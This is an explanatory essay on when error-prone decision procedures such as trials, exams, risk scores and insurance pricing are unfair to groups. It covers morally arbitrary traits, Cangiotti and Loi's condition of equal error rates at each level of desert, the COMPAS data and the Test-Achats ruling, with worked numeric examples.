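# Morally arbitrary traits and group unfairness in decision procedures that make mistakes

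## Procedures that make mistakes, and how the mistakes are counted

A procedure is a rule that assigns a benefit or a burden to each person it applies to. Examples include criminal trials, entrance exams, job interviews and the formulas banks use to approve loans. Nearly all procedures make mistakes, and the mistakes may affect some kinds of people more often than others. Philosophers, lawyers, psychologists and computer scientists have tried to say when that makes a procedure unfair to a group.

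Two innocent defendants face the same charge of burglary, and the court convicts one and acquits the other. The conviction is plainly unjust to the first defendant, and the difference between the two is also hard to justify, since they deserved the same verdict. Cangiotti and Loi (2022), in *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice*, call such a difference unjust "but not necessarily unfair". They reserve "unfair" for cases where innocent members of one group run a greater risk of conviction than innocent members of another, which a single pair of verdicts cannot reveal.

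Suppose a court convicts an innocent woman and acquits an innocent man on the same morning. This doesn't show how the court treats women in general, because a court that errs equally often with everyone will sometimes do the same. But suppose the court has tried 200 innocent women and 200 innocent men over the years, and has convicted 40 of the women and 10 of the men. An innocent woman's risk of conviction was then 20%, four times an innocent man's 5%. Because sex is a morally arbitrary trait here, meaning that being a woman is no reason to convict anybody, this difference is grounds for a complaint on behalf of women as a group.

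Cangiotti and Loi found the same thought in a legal argument about evidence. According to that argument, equal protection of the law gives innocent defendants a right not to run a higher risk of mistaken conviction than other innocent people who face similar charges. This counts against using statistical profiles as proof of guilt, because innocent people who happen to fit the profile would run a greater risk than those who do not.

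### Perfect, imperfect and pure procedures

Not every procedure is open to this complaint. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) sorted procedures by whether a standard for the right outcome exists apart from the procedure and, if so, whether any procedure is sure to meet it.

Rawls's example of perfect procedural justice is dividing a cake among several people, where the fair division is an equal one. One of them cuts the cake and must take the last piece. The cutter can expect to be left with the smallest piece, so he does best by making all the pieces the same size. The standard (equal pieces) is set before the procedure, and the procedure is certain to meet it, at least if the cutter can cut evenly and wants as much cake as he can get. Rawls thought such cases were rare, if not impossible, where much of practical interest is at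 stake.

Rawls's example of imperfect procedural justice is a criminal trial. The court should find the defendant guilty if and only if he committed the offence, and this standard is independent of the trial procedure. But nobody knows how to write rules of evidence that always lead to the right verdict. At best, legal rules produce it most of the time. Rawls added that a trial can reach the wrong verdict even when everyone involved follows the law and behaves properly. An innocent man may look guilty through what he called "a fortuitous combination of circumstances", and the injustice is then no one's fault.

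Pure procedural justice has no separate standard for a fair outcome. If people freely place a series of fair bets without cheating, the resulting distribution of money is fair because it came about in that way. Nobody could have worked out the fair distribution without the betting. *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, gives the example of a lottery and describes the contrast as one of direction. The justice of the outcomes determines whether a procedure is just in the case of cakes and trials, whereas a just procedure makes the outcome just in the case of lotteries and bets.

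Only imperfect procedures can distribute their mistakes unequally. A perfect trial would convict no innocent people, so the conviction rate among the innocent would be zero for every group. A lottery has no mistakes to count. If somebody rigs it against one group, the complaint is that the organisers did not run a fair lottery, not that the winner deserved to lose.

People can disagree about which kind a real procedure belongs to. If places at a medical school ought to go to the ablest applicants, the entrance exam is an imperfect procedure, and one can ask how often it turns away able women and able men. If no applicant has a better claim than any other, and the school draws names from a hat, that question does not arise. Cangiotti and Loi also insist that the standard does not depend on whether anyone can check it. A defendant may be innocent even though all the evidence points to guilt,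 and a conviction is then a mistake that no court will ever record. This is a serious obstacle to measuring mistakes, but one can still define them, and hypothetical defendants are enough for that purpose.

### Reading the table from the facts and from the verdict

The definitions all use conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing among the cases in which another holds. The probability of conviction given innocence is the share of innocent defendants whom the court convicted. It is written P(convicted | innocent), with the bar read as "given". The order matters, because P(innocent | convicted) is the share of convicted defendants who are innocent.

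Here are 100 invented defendants, with the facts in the rows and the verdicts in the columns.

| | Convicted | Acquitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guilty** | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| **Innocent** | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| **Total** | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Statisticians call the four inner cells a confusion matrix. They also call one of the two possible results "positive", as doctors do with a test for a disease. Which result gets that name is a matter of convention. From here on, a positive is a conviction, even though that is the bad result for the defendant. The 72 guilty people the court convicted are true positives, and the 3 innocent people it convicted are false positives. The 8 guilty people who went free are false negatives, and the 17 innocent people who went free are true negatives.

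Each error rate is calculated among only the defendants who are actually innocent or only those who are actually guilty, so it uses a single row of the table. The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent defendants whom the court convicts, which is 3 out of 20, or 15%. The *false negative rate* is the share of guilty defendants whom it acquits, which is 8 out of 80, or 10%.

The predictive value of a verdict is the share of people given that verdict for whom it is correct, calculated down the verdict's column. Of the 75 people whom the court convicted, 72 are guilty, so the predictive value of a conviction is 96%. Of the 25 whom it acquitted, 17 are innocent, so the predictive value of an acquittal is 68%.

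The three wrongly convicted people thus make up 15% of the innocent and 4% of the convicted. A defendant who knows that she is innocent needs the first figure, because it tells her how likely the court is to convict her. The second is more useful to a prison visitor who knows that a man has been convicted and wants to know how likely he is to be innocent.

The *base rate*, the share of a group that has the property in question, connects the two readings. Here the property is guilt, and the base rate among these defendants is 80%. Suppose the same court, with the same error rates, tries another 100 people, of whom only 20 are guilty. It convicts 18 of the guilty (90%, as before) and 12 of the 80 innocent (15%, as before). Only 18 of the 30 convictions are correct, so the predictive value of a conviction drops from 96% to 60%. An innocent person's risk of conviction is the same in both groups,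 but the predictive value is lower in the second because more of the defendants are innocent.

The best-known real table of this sort comes from Broward County in Florida, where courts used a program called COMPAS to score defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. *Machine Bias*, a May 2016 investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, reported that the program was biased against black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gave the counts behind that claim. In this table, a score of 5 or more corresponds to a conviction, and a new arrest within two years corresponds to guilt.

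| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Predictive value of a higher-risk score | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have received a higher-risk score as white defendants who did not reoffend. Yet a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups, and if anything slightly more reliable for black defendants. The program's maker, Northpointe, disputed the analysis. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, argued that the analysis relied on faulty statistics and had not shown the program to be racially biased.

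It is easy to confuse the two ways of reading such a table. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as the number of wrong positive predictions divided by all positive predictions, which is a share of a column, not a row. On ProPublica's counts, that share is 37% for black defendants and 41% for white ones, so white defendants come off worse by this measure, while black defendants come off worse when the rate is calculated by row from the same data.

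### Where the question came from

Rawls contributed the idea that a procedure can fail to meet a standard without anyone being at fault. His discussion of trials concerns individual miscarriages of justice, however, and doesn't address how they are distributed across groups.

People who designed tests were already asking that second question. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in American employment and federally funded education, psychologists began to ask what would make an exam or hiring test unfair. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traced this work and found most of the modern definitions in it. In 1966 Robert Guion wrote that unfair discrimination exists when people with equal chances of succeeding in a job have unequal chances of getting it. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that a test should accept the same share of the people who would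 succeed, whatever their group. That same year Robert Linn described the condition of equal predictive values but did not recommend it, and by 1976 Petersen and Novick were considering both error rates together. The research then mostly stopped. The definitions conflicted, and there was no generally accepted way to choose between them. In 2001 Cole called the results disappointing.

Computer scientists had returned to the subject several years before the dispute over COMPAS, and in many of their papers they required a procedure to accept the same share of each group. Equal error rates became prominent in 2016, during that dispute. The idea behind them, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) put it in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, is that once we fix the correct answer for a person, the chance of a mistake should not depend on that person's group.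 Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, applied a four-cell table much like the one above to the Broward County data, counting a high-risk label as the positive.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) named equal error rates "equalized odds". It also defined a weaker condition, "equal opportunity", which requires equal error rates only among people who merit the good result, such as borrowers who would repay. The labels can confuse readers who move between these papers, because Hardt and colleagues count the good result as the positive. In a courtroom, their true positive rate would be the share of innocent defendants whom the court acquits. Equal opportunity would therefore mean equal false positive rates if a conviction were counted as the positive.

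All of this work measured mistakes against recorded outcomes, such as a repaid loan or a new arrest, which can be poor stand-ins for what people deserve. In ProPublica's table, a man who committed another burglary in Broward County but was never caught appears among those who did not reoffend. Cangiotti and Loi kept the form of the 2016 condition but replaced the recorded outcome with the fact that would justify the verdict, whether or not anyone can observe it. This connects the condition back to Rawls's imperfect procedures. They also extended it from race or sex to every morally arbitrary trait. They proved that, under this general condition, a procedure that makes mistakes cannot guarantee fairness unless it decides partly by chance or gives everybody the same verdict.

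## What makes a trait morally arbitrary

Being left-handed or born in June is no more a reason to convict somebody than being a woman is. Cangiotti and Loi generalize this idea in their definition of a morally arbitrary trait. Their definition starts with a benefit or burden, such as a hospital bed or a conviction, and a theory of what, if anything, justifies giving it to some people and not to others. If J is the feature that the theory picks out, every feature that is not a possible value of J is morally arbitrary for that benefit or burden.

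In a burglary trial, J has two values, innocent and guilty. The defendant's sex, her accent and the day of her hearing are not part of J, so they are all arbitrary. J can also combine several features. If a hospital ought to give its beds to the patients who are most ill and most likely to recover, then severity of illness and chance of recovery both belong to J, so neither is arbitrary.

Under this definition, a trait is arbitrary only with respect to a particular good. Perfect pitch is arbitrary in a criminal trial but perhaps not in a choir audition. For any one good, though, there are no degrees of arbitrariness. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, point out that if need is what justifies unequal outcomes, being born on an odd day of the month is as arbitrary as being a woman. Few people would protest on behalf of everyone born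 on an odd day, and Loi and colleagues limit their own test of fairness to traits that mark out socially salient groups, a limit the broad definition does not have.

### Need, effort and contribution

Cangiotti and Loi call J "desert" or "merit", but they don't mean that rewards should go to the talented or the virtuous. Loi and colleagues write "desert*" and call it "a mere placeholder" for whatever justifies the inequality.

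A trait can be morally arbitrary in a decision even if it affects what people deserve in the everyday sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives the example of a grandfather who leaves his entire fortune to a rich, vicious grandchild and nothing to a poor, kind one. The heir is legally entitled to the money but does not deserve it. A probate court should still hand it over, because the trait that justifies its decision (J) is being named in a valid will, and kindness is arbitrary there.

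The encyclopedia also describes an employee who works hard, produces a lot, is loyal to the firm and needs more money because of illness in his family. Most people would agree that he deserves a raise, but they may disagree about why. If need justifies higher pay, his productivity is arbitrary, and a less productive colleague with the same needs has an equal claim. If contribution justifies it, the illness is arbitrary.

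Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, illustrates a similar disagreement with an example about money. Alice and Bob are dividing $10 from a joint venture. Alice contributed $3 and Bob contributed $2. Alice had worked for only $1 of her contribution and got the other $2 through luck, while Bob had worked for all of his.

| What justifies unequal shares | Alice | Bob | What is arbitrary |
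|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | $6.00 | $4.00 | Whether a stake came from work or luck |
| Effort | $3.33 | $6.67 | The part of a stake that came from luck |
| Nothing | $5.00 | $5.00 | Every difference between them |

A division by need would depend on facts the example leaves out, such as whether Bob can pay his rent. It would make both the stakes and the work morally arbitrary.

Theories of justice disagree about which traits are morally arbitrary. Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are just when they reflect choices for which people are responsible, so they consider the social class of a person's parents arbitrary. Huub Brouwer and Thomas Mulligan, who call themselves desertists, would reward people for valuable contributions even when luck made them possible. On their view, a chemist who discovers a cure by accident deserves a reward, though a luck egalitarian may see the discovery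 as only good luck. David Miller thinks which traits matter depends on the relationship between people. Need counts within a family or close community, contribution counts within a firm, and citizens have equal claims on the state. On Miller's view, a woman's illness can be a reason for her family to give her more and still be arbitrary when her employer sets her wages.

The definition gets all its moral content from the theory of J. An aristocrat who thinks that noble birth justifies high office will include noble birth in J, so a commoner's low birth will not count as arbitrary. Loi and colleagues accept this, and would let people test a procedure against whatever account of just outcomes it is supposed to serve, even if no philosopher has defended that account. Refuting the aristocrat, or calling any trait arbitrary, therefore requires a separate argument about what justifies the outcome.

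### Why sex is no ground for a conviction

For sex and criminal verdicts that argument is short:

1. Only guilt of the offence justifies convicting a defendant.
2. Guilt consists in what the defendant did and in what she knew or intended at the time.
3. Being a woman or a man is neither an act nor something a person knows or intends.

Sex is therefore not part of guilt. In a trial, J stands for guilt, so sex is morally arbitrary there. All three premises are open to objection.

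Somebody who judges courts purely by their results may deny that only guilt justifies a conviction. Suppose that a mob will riot unless the court convicts somebody, and that convicting one innocent man would save lives. Hardly anyone would say that he deserves punishment because punishing him would have good consequences, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why not. Joel Feinberg, whose 1970 work shaped the modern debate, mentioned the principle that a person can deserve something only because of a fact about that person. But it is a fact about this man that punishing him would have good consequences, so the principle does not exclude him. A stricter principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Rawls among others, adds that the person must be responsible for the fact. That rules out the claim that the man deserves punishment, but it also rules out claims that seem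 perfectly good. Diners whom a restaurant has poisoned deserve compensation, and a sick child deserves care, though none of them is responsible for being ill.

These counterexamples all concern compensation or care, so one can still hold that nobody deserves punishment for something he isn't responsible for. The argument about verdicts needs only this restricted principle. Desertists who let luck affect what people deserve, as Brouwer and Mulligan do, cannot exclude sex merely because nobody chooses it, but they can still say that being a woman does not wrong anybody. A committed consequentialist will reject even the restricted principle, but would take J to be the good results of a conviction, and a defendant's sex would still not be J.

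The law sometimes makes guilt depend on more than conduct. In England only a woman can commit infanticide, an offence that covers a mother who kills her baby while her mind is still disturbed from giving birth. Sex is part of the legal definition, but conduct still separates the guilty women from the innocent ones. Laws against being a certain kind of person are a harder case. California made it a crime to be addicted to narcotics until the US Supreme Court struck the law down in 1962. If a parliament made it a crime to be a woman, every woman would be guilty in law but none would deserve punishment. The argument therefore has to use "guilt" in a moral sense. This fits Miller's account of desert, which ties desert in its central sense to performances, the things a person intentionally does.

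Finally, the fact that men commit most burglaries is at most evidence against a man on trial for burglary. Philosophers have discussed a stronger case, in which a court knows for certain that someone will commit a crime next year. Many deny that he deserves punishment before he has acted, even though he already has the property of being a future criminal. The principle behind this is that whatever makes a person deserve something must come before he deserves it, and it has disputed counterexamples. If certainty about a future crime is not a ground for punishing someone, a raised probability is surely not one either.

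### Grounds and evidence

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general form of a desert claim as "S deserves M in virtue of B", where S is a person, M is a way of treating her and B is the basis. The words "in virtue of" separate grounds from evidence. A fingerprint on a safe can help to convict a burglar, but it isn't why he deserves conviction. He would deserve it just as much if he had worn gloves, and a locksmith who left the same print while repairing the safe would not deserve it at all. So one can test a trait by changing it while holding fixed what the person did. If what the person deserves stays the same, the trait is at best evidence.

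Cangiotti and Loi's definition makes all evidence morally arbitrary, including both fingerprints and the defendant's sex. They expected readers to object that a sign that tracks innocence fairly well is not arbitrary. They answer that most people would find it unfair to decide verdicts by sex even if sex tracked guilt fairly well. This shows that correlation is not enough to make a criterion fair, but it doesn't explain what distinguishes sex from better kinds of evidence. Cangiotti and Loi present that as a problem for philosophers to solve.

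Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed in 1986 that good evidence has a suitable causal connection with the particular crime. For example, a burglary explains a fingerprint left at the scene, but it doesn't explain why the defendant is a man. This is a plausible reason for courts to accept the fingerprint as evidence but not the defendant's sex. However, an innocent locksmith still runs a higher risk of conviction than other innocent people.

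Leben finds the same difficulty in parole decisions. Someone who thinks treatment should depend on effort might let a risk score use a prisoner's earlier convictions but not his parents' education, even if their education predicted reoffending extremely well. Leben writes that the challenge is to specify exactly which factors are legitimate. Earlier convictions are not clearly legitimate in every setting. In a trial for a new burglary they are only evidence, and a reformed burglar who is innocent this time has reason to resent their use.

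### Undeserved talents

"Arbitrary" has another meaning in political philosophy. Rawls argued that nobody deserves the talents or family they are born with, and he called such factors "arbitrary from a moral point of view". He concluded that differences in talent do not by themselves justify differences in income. In his view, talented people may earn more only under arrangements that also benefit the worst off.

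Rawls called talents morally arbitrary, meaning that people have not earned them. Cangiotti and Loi ask instead whether a trait justifies a particular outcome. Whether someone earned a trait does not settle that question. A violinist did nothing to earn her good ear, but if an orchestra should choose the people who play best, it should consider how well she plays. A soldier may have fully earned his medal for bravery, but the medal is no reason to acquit him of burglary.

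Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that people can deserve something without deserving the basis for it. The poisoned diners support him, because they did nothing to earn their claim to compensation. If he is right, we cannot move from one meaning to the other by reasoning that since nobody deserves her talent, nobody deserves what she gains by it. That reasoning would also rule out effort, since Rawls himself thought that a person's willingness to make an effort depends partly on natural ability and family. If everything that rests on unearned luck is irrelevant, hardly anything is left for J to be. A strict egalitarian might welcome that, but could no longer say that an entrance exam had turned away the wrong people.

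Rawls also argued against the idea that justice means happiness in proportion to virtue. Some of his objections were that a government would have trouble matching the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory limited to things like jobs, money and political rights is more plausible and would not give governments that task.

### Car insurance and the Test-Achats ruling

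The difference between grounds and evidence matters a great deal in insurance. A 2004 European directive prohibited insurers from charging men and women different premiums in new contracts, but let governments make exceptions where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium made an exception for life insurance. The consumer organisation Test-Achats and two private individuals challenged the Belgian law, and the Belgian Constitutional Court asked the EU's highest court whether the directive could allow such exceptions.

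An Advocate General gives that court an independent opinion before the judges rule. Juliane Kokott (2010), in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, advised it to strike down the exception, against the view of every government and EU institution that took part. She noted that nobody would let a health insurer set premiums by skin colour, even though the risk of skin cancer varies with it, and she saw no reason to protect people less against distinctions by sex. She argued that people have no influence over their sex and that, unlike age, it doesn't naturally change. She added that how long people live depends heavily on their work, diet, drug use and exercise, and that insurers who charge by sex use it as "a kind of substitute criterion" for these because it is easier to record.

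Kokott's argument combines both meanings of "arbitrary". Sex is unearned because nobody chooses it, but this can't settle the matter, since nobody chooses their age either and insurers may still base premiums on it. The point about substitutes is stronger because it concerns whether sex is itself a reason for a higher premium or only a sign of such a reason.

In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union reached the same result for a narrower reason. The directive was based on the premise that men and women are in comparable situations for insurance purposes, and an exception with no time limit worked against its purpose. The court declared the exception invalid from 21 December 2012. The Belgian law concerned life insurance, but the exception had covered every kind of insurance, so car insurers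 also had to change their prices.

The legal scholar Margarida Lima Rego describes the ruling as a sharp turn from the traditional view that insurers may use almost any criterion that actuarial findings support. In Insurance Europe's *Reaction to European gender ruling*, the insurers' federation complained that the judges had not addressed how private insurance works and had challenged the principle of pricing by risk. Henry Engelhardt, chief executive of the insurer Admiral, said the Court had confused "equal" treatment with "the same" treatment, according to European Sources Online's *Court outlaws use of gender to assess risk*. In his view, men and women already received equal treatment because insurers assessed their risk factors in the same way.

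The two sides have different theories of J. On one theory, differences in how carefully people drive justify charging one driver more than another. Sex is then only evidence of how carefully someone drives, and a careful man who pays extra for being a man is paying for other men's crashes. On the other theory, the justification is the expected cost of insuring the driver, given everything the insurer knows. Any fact that improves the estimate then bears directly on what the driver should pay, so sex is not arbitrary if it predicts accidents. This second theory makes sense of Engelhardt's complaint, but it would also justify higher premiums based on skin colour wherever skin colour predicted claims. An insurer who accepts the ban on pricing by race therefore needs some further principle.

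The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) try to base such a principle on the idea of "true risk factors in their own right". Car insurers may charge more for a powerful engine, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars. They may not charge by the driver's height or weight, which would presumably be a way of charging men more without mentioning sex. This is a sensible rule for regulators, but a careful driver with a powerful engine still pays for the careless ones. If careful driving is what matters, engine power differs from sex only in being better evidence of it.

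The directive also prevents insurers from charging women higher premiums to cover the costs of pregnancy, even though only women have those costs and sex is therefore more than a rough proxy here. The Commission describes the rule as a form of solidarity, which suggests that lawmakers sometimes protect a trait because they want everyone to share a cost rather than because they think the trait is arbitrary.

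### Screening, casting, age and birth dates

Medical need justifies a screening test, and sex is excellent evidence of that need but does not itself justify the test. This is true even though medical screening looks like the clearest case in which sex is not arbitrary. The European Commission, for example, lets insurers ask women for mammograms and men for prostate tests. But need depends on the person's body. A woman whose surgeon has removed her cervix does not need cervical screening, and a transgender man who still has a cervix does.

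Breast cancer is a harder case because men can get it too, though rarely. According to the Commission, a woman with a family history of the disease will generally pay an additional premium, but there is no reason to charge a man more for the same history. If a person's need for a mammogram is their risk of having a tumour, sex helps to determine the need. If the need is the tumour itself, a man with a tumour needs the test as much as a woman with one, and a programme that invites only women fails him for an arbitrary reason. Most people would probably still accept the programme, because screening men would find few tumours for the cost, while agreeing that he needed the test.

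When a director casts a play, J is roughly how well a performer would play the part. Whether sex belongs to J depends on the production. Sarah Bernhardt played Hamlet in 1899, and Nancy Cartwright voices Bart Simpson. Sex may matter in a film that aims at realism, and American employment regulators accept it as a genuine qualification where authenticity requires it, giving an actor or actress as their example. The danger is that "playing the part well" comes to include whatever audiences like. If spectators dislike seeing black actors as kings, a theory that counts their dislike makes race part of J. A defensible theory therefore has to say which audience tastes a director may consider.

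A trait such as age may be arbitrary over only part of its range. Under English law a child of nine cannot commit a crime, so age bears on guilt there, but the difference between a defendant of thirty and one of fifty is arbitrary. Car insurance raises the same problem with age as with sex, because young drivers make more claims on average and a careful nineteen-year-old pays more as a result. People often defend this pricing by saying that everyone is young once, so the higher premiums even out over a lifetime. That is a reason to worry less about it, but it doesn't make age a better measure of how a nineteen-year-old drives.

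Birth dates are about as arbitrary as a trait can be, which sometimes makes them useful. In December 1969 the US government drew birthdays at random to decide which young men to call up first for the Vietnam War. Nobody deserved to go to war for being born on 14 September, the first date drawn. The defence of the method was that no man in the draw had a better claim than the others to stay at home. So using an arbitrary trait is not always unjust. It becomes a problem when there is a reason to treat people differently and the trait gives people with the same claim different outcomes.

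### Lists of protected attributes

Discrimination law mostly relies on lists of protected traits. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, for example, prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race, religion, disability or age. Such lists omit some morally arbitrary traits, such as left-handedness, and include traits that can be a legitimate reason for a decision, as religion is when a church chooses a priest.

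Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, argues that lists of protected traits cannot distinguish wrongful treatment from other treatment. The lists name groups that have suffered discrimination in the past, so explaining discrimination as the wrongful treatment of those groups is circular. They also leave out educational record and lifestyle, which are behind much social disadvantage, and a scoring program can unfairly harm groups so specific that nobody has noticed them before. Yet the lists include traits that can justify unequal treatment, such as age, which Hinsch illustrates with the higher premiums young drivers pay.

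Hinsch adds that ignoring a trait may hurt the people the law is meant to protect. Women cause fewer traffic accidents than men on average, but they pay the same when insurers ignore sex. Women might also get better credit scores if lenders could consider sex, though Hinsch calls the evidence inconclusive. A program with enough data can also usually infer a person's sex from other facts. Hinsch concludes that we can tell whether a trait justifies unequal treatment only by looking at the decision's purpose and context.

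Cangiotti and Loi could agree with that conclusion, since on their definition a trait is arbitrary only for a particular good. They also avoid the circle because they start from what justifies the outcome, not from a group's history. A law can forbid conduct without specifying what is wrong with it. Police can enforce a speed limit even though it doesn't specify what makes driving dangerous and some people could safely exceed it. Lists of traits can likewise direct enforcement to the traits whose use has caused the most harm. They can also allow exceptions, and Hinsch cites a German statute that permits unequal treatment if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. He objects that courts and the public still treat the listed traits as the mark of unfairness, but this is more an objection to how people use the lists than to having them.

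The remark about women's premiums is also weaker than it looks, because pricing by sex would make insurance cheaper for women who drive badly and more expensive for men who drive well. If programs can infer sex from other data, that is a good reason to check their results as well as their inputs, but it doesn't justify letting them use sex openly.

Hinsch would define discriminatory practices as those that track personal characteristics and impose unreasonable burdens on the people who have them. But whether a burden is unreasonable depends on what would justify it, which is the question J was meant to answer. Hinsch's answer for the fairness of the procedure itself relies on prediction. A sound score with a legitimate purpose justifies a disadvantage if its verdicts are equally reliable for every group, and people with the same predictive features count as equal cases.

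Hinsch's real disagreement with Cangiotti and Loi is about which people count as equal cases. Hinsch imagines an ambitious young woman who has never thought of leaving her career. An employer hesitates to hire her because women leave promising careers for family reasons more often than men do. If people with the same predictive features are equal cases, her equals are the applicants who share hers, including her sex. For Cangiotti and Loi, she is the equal of any man who would do the job as well and stay as long, so women like her have a complaint if employers hire them less often than such men.

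## Comparing outcomes among equally deserving people

That complaint compares women with men who deserve the same treatment, and with no other men. To put the comparison in symbols, let U be what the procedure gives a person. U=1 is the favourable outcome, such as an acquittal or a job offer, and U=0 is the unfavourable one. In a trial, J (desert) is 1 for the innocent and 0 for the guilty. G is the person's group. A procedure is *group-fair* when

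P(U=0 | J=j, G=g) is the same for every group g, at each level j of desert.

Defendants in a trial have two levels of desert, guilty and innocent, so there are two requirements. Innocent defendants must run the same risk of conviction whatever their group, and so must guilty defendants. The guilty may run a higher risk than the innocent, as they do in any decent court. Acquittals need no separate requirement, because the court acquits everyone it does not convict.

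Cangiotti and Loi state this correctly in words, but the second line of their formal definition contains a misprint. It equates the conviction rate for innocent members of one group with the rate for *guilty* members of the same group, which would hold only if the court ignored guilt. The line should equate the rates for innocent members of the two groups.

Cangiotti and Loi keep the requirement about the guilty, since two guilty people deserve the same verdict. This requirement is easier to doubt than the one about the innocent, because a convicted burglar who is guilty got what he deserved, and it may seem odd for him to complain that female burglars get away with it more often. Hardt and colleagues' weaker condition, equal opportunity, drops it. But few people would be indifferent if courts let off the guilty members of one ethnic group twice as often as those of another, which is a reason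 to keep both requirements.

### Ten thousand defendants

Cangiotti and Loi illustrate the condition with 6,000 men, of whom 2,000 are guilty, and 4,000 women, of whom 500 are guilty. The court convicts three quarters of the guilty and one tenth of the innocent in each group.

| | Guilty | Guilty and convicted | Innocent | Innocent and convicted | All convicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Men** | 2,000 | 1,500 (75%) | 4,000 | 400 (10%) | 1,900 of 6,000 (31.7%) |
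| **Women** | 500 | 375 (75%) | 3,500 | 350 (10%) | 725 of 4,000 (18.1%) |

Two more misprints may confuse anyone who checks these figures against the paper. Cangiotti and Loi give the population as 12,000, but the men and women add up to 10,000. They also swap the values of J in the equations for the two groups. As printed, the equations describe a court that convicts 3,000 innocent men and only 200 guilty ones. The conviction numbers they give afterwards match the correct equations.

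The court is group-fair with respect to sex, yet it convicts 31.7% of the men and 18.1% of the women. The whole of that gap comes from the base rates. A group's overall conviction rate is its guilty share times 75%, plus its innocent share times 10%. A third of the men are guilty but only an eighth of the women, so the gap between the overall rates is

(0.75 − 0.10) × (1/3 − 1/8) = 0.135, or 13.5 percentage points.

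This product is zero only if the two groups have the same base rate or the court convicts innocent and guilty defendants at the same rate. So if a court can tell guilt from innocence at all, and does so equally well for both sexes, it will convict a larger share of defendants from whichever sex has the larger share of guilty defendants.

Convicting women at the same overall rate as men would harm innocent women. The court would have to convict about 542 more women, but only 125 guilty women are still free, so at least 417 of the new convictions would be wrongful.

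Although the court's error rates are the same for men and women, about half of the convicted women are guilty, compared with 79% of the convicted men. Some people think comparing these percentages is a better test of fairness than comparing error rates.

### The same overall rate, and an unfair court

Suppose that a second court tries the same 10,000 people and convicts a quarter of each sex. It convicts 1,500 men, all of them guilty, and 1,000 women, of whom 375 are guilty and 625 innocent. The guilty again face a 75% chance of conviction whatever their sex. But no innocent men are convicted, while 625 of the 3,500 innocent women, or 17.9%, go to prison, a difference that doesn't show in the overall conviction rates.

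The second court is also more accurate, because it convicts as many guilty people as the first but 625 innocent people instead of 750. Somebody who cared only about the number of miscarriages of justice would prefer the second court, and that preference is not obviously wrong. The objection is that women bear all of the risk of wrongful conviction.

The second court could meet that objection by raising its conviction rate for innocent men to 17.9% as well. That would make it group-fair, but it would add about 714 wrongful convictions and benefit no woman. The condition concerns only how a procedure's mistakes are distributed across groups, so it has to be combined with another standard for how many mistakes are tolerable.

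### Several grades of merit

Cangiotti and Loi use two levels of desert but note that their argument extends to more. Suppose a university ought to admit the applicants who would do best on the course, and applicants fall into four grades according to how well they would do. The kind of school they went to is then morally arbitrary. The university judges merit imperfectly, but applicants of the same grade have the same chance of being accepted whichever of two kinds of school they went to.

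| Merit | Chance of acceptance | Private-school applicants | Accepted | State-school applicants | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 80% | 300 | 240 | 200 | 160 |
| Good | 50% | 400 | 200 | 600 | 300 |
| Fair | 20% | 200 | 40 | 800 | 160 |
| Weak | 5% | 100 | 5 | 400 | 20 |
| **All** | | 1,000 | 485 (48.5%) | 2,000 | 640 (32%) |

As with the first court, the overall rates differ even though the procedure is group-fair. Having several grades also creates complications that don't arise in a trial.

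First, the grades have to be fine enough. If an inspector lumped the excellent and good applicants together as "deserving", the university would seem to accept 62.9% of the deserving private-school applicants and only 57.5% of the deserving state-school ones. That gap appears only because a larger share of the deserving private-school applicants are excellent.

Lumping excellent and good applicants together can also hide unfairness. Suppose the university took only 120 of the 200 excellent state-school applicants (60%) and made up the difference by taking 340 of the 600 good ones (57%). The totals would not change. But excellent applicants would now do better if they came from private schools, and good applicants would do better if they came from state schools, so the university would not consistently favour either kind of school.

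Scarcity, like error, can give equally deserving people different outcomes. The university has 1,125 places, so even if it judged merit perfectly, it would take all 500 excellent applicants and have 625 places left for 1,000 good ones. It would have to turn away 375 good applicants without having misjudged anyone. The condition still applies to them. If the university gave places to all 400 good private-school applicants first, only 225 of the 600 good state-school applicants would get in, and the rest could fairly complain.

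### The size of a gap, and the part luck plays

As defined, group fairness is all or nothing, but some unfair procedures are much worse than others. The court that convicted 40 of 200 innocent women and 10 of 200 innocent men had false conviction rates of 20% and 5%. The *difference* between these rates is 15 percentage points, and their *ratio* is 4.

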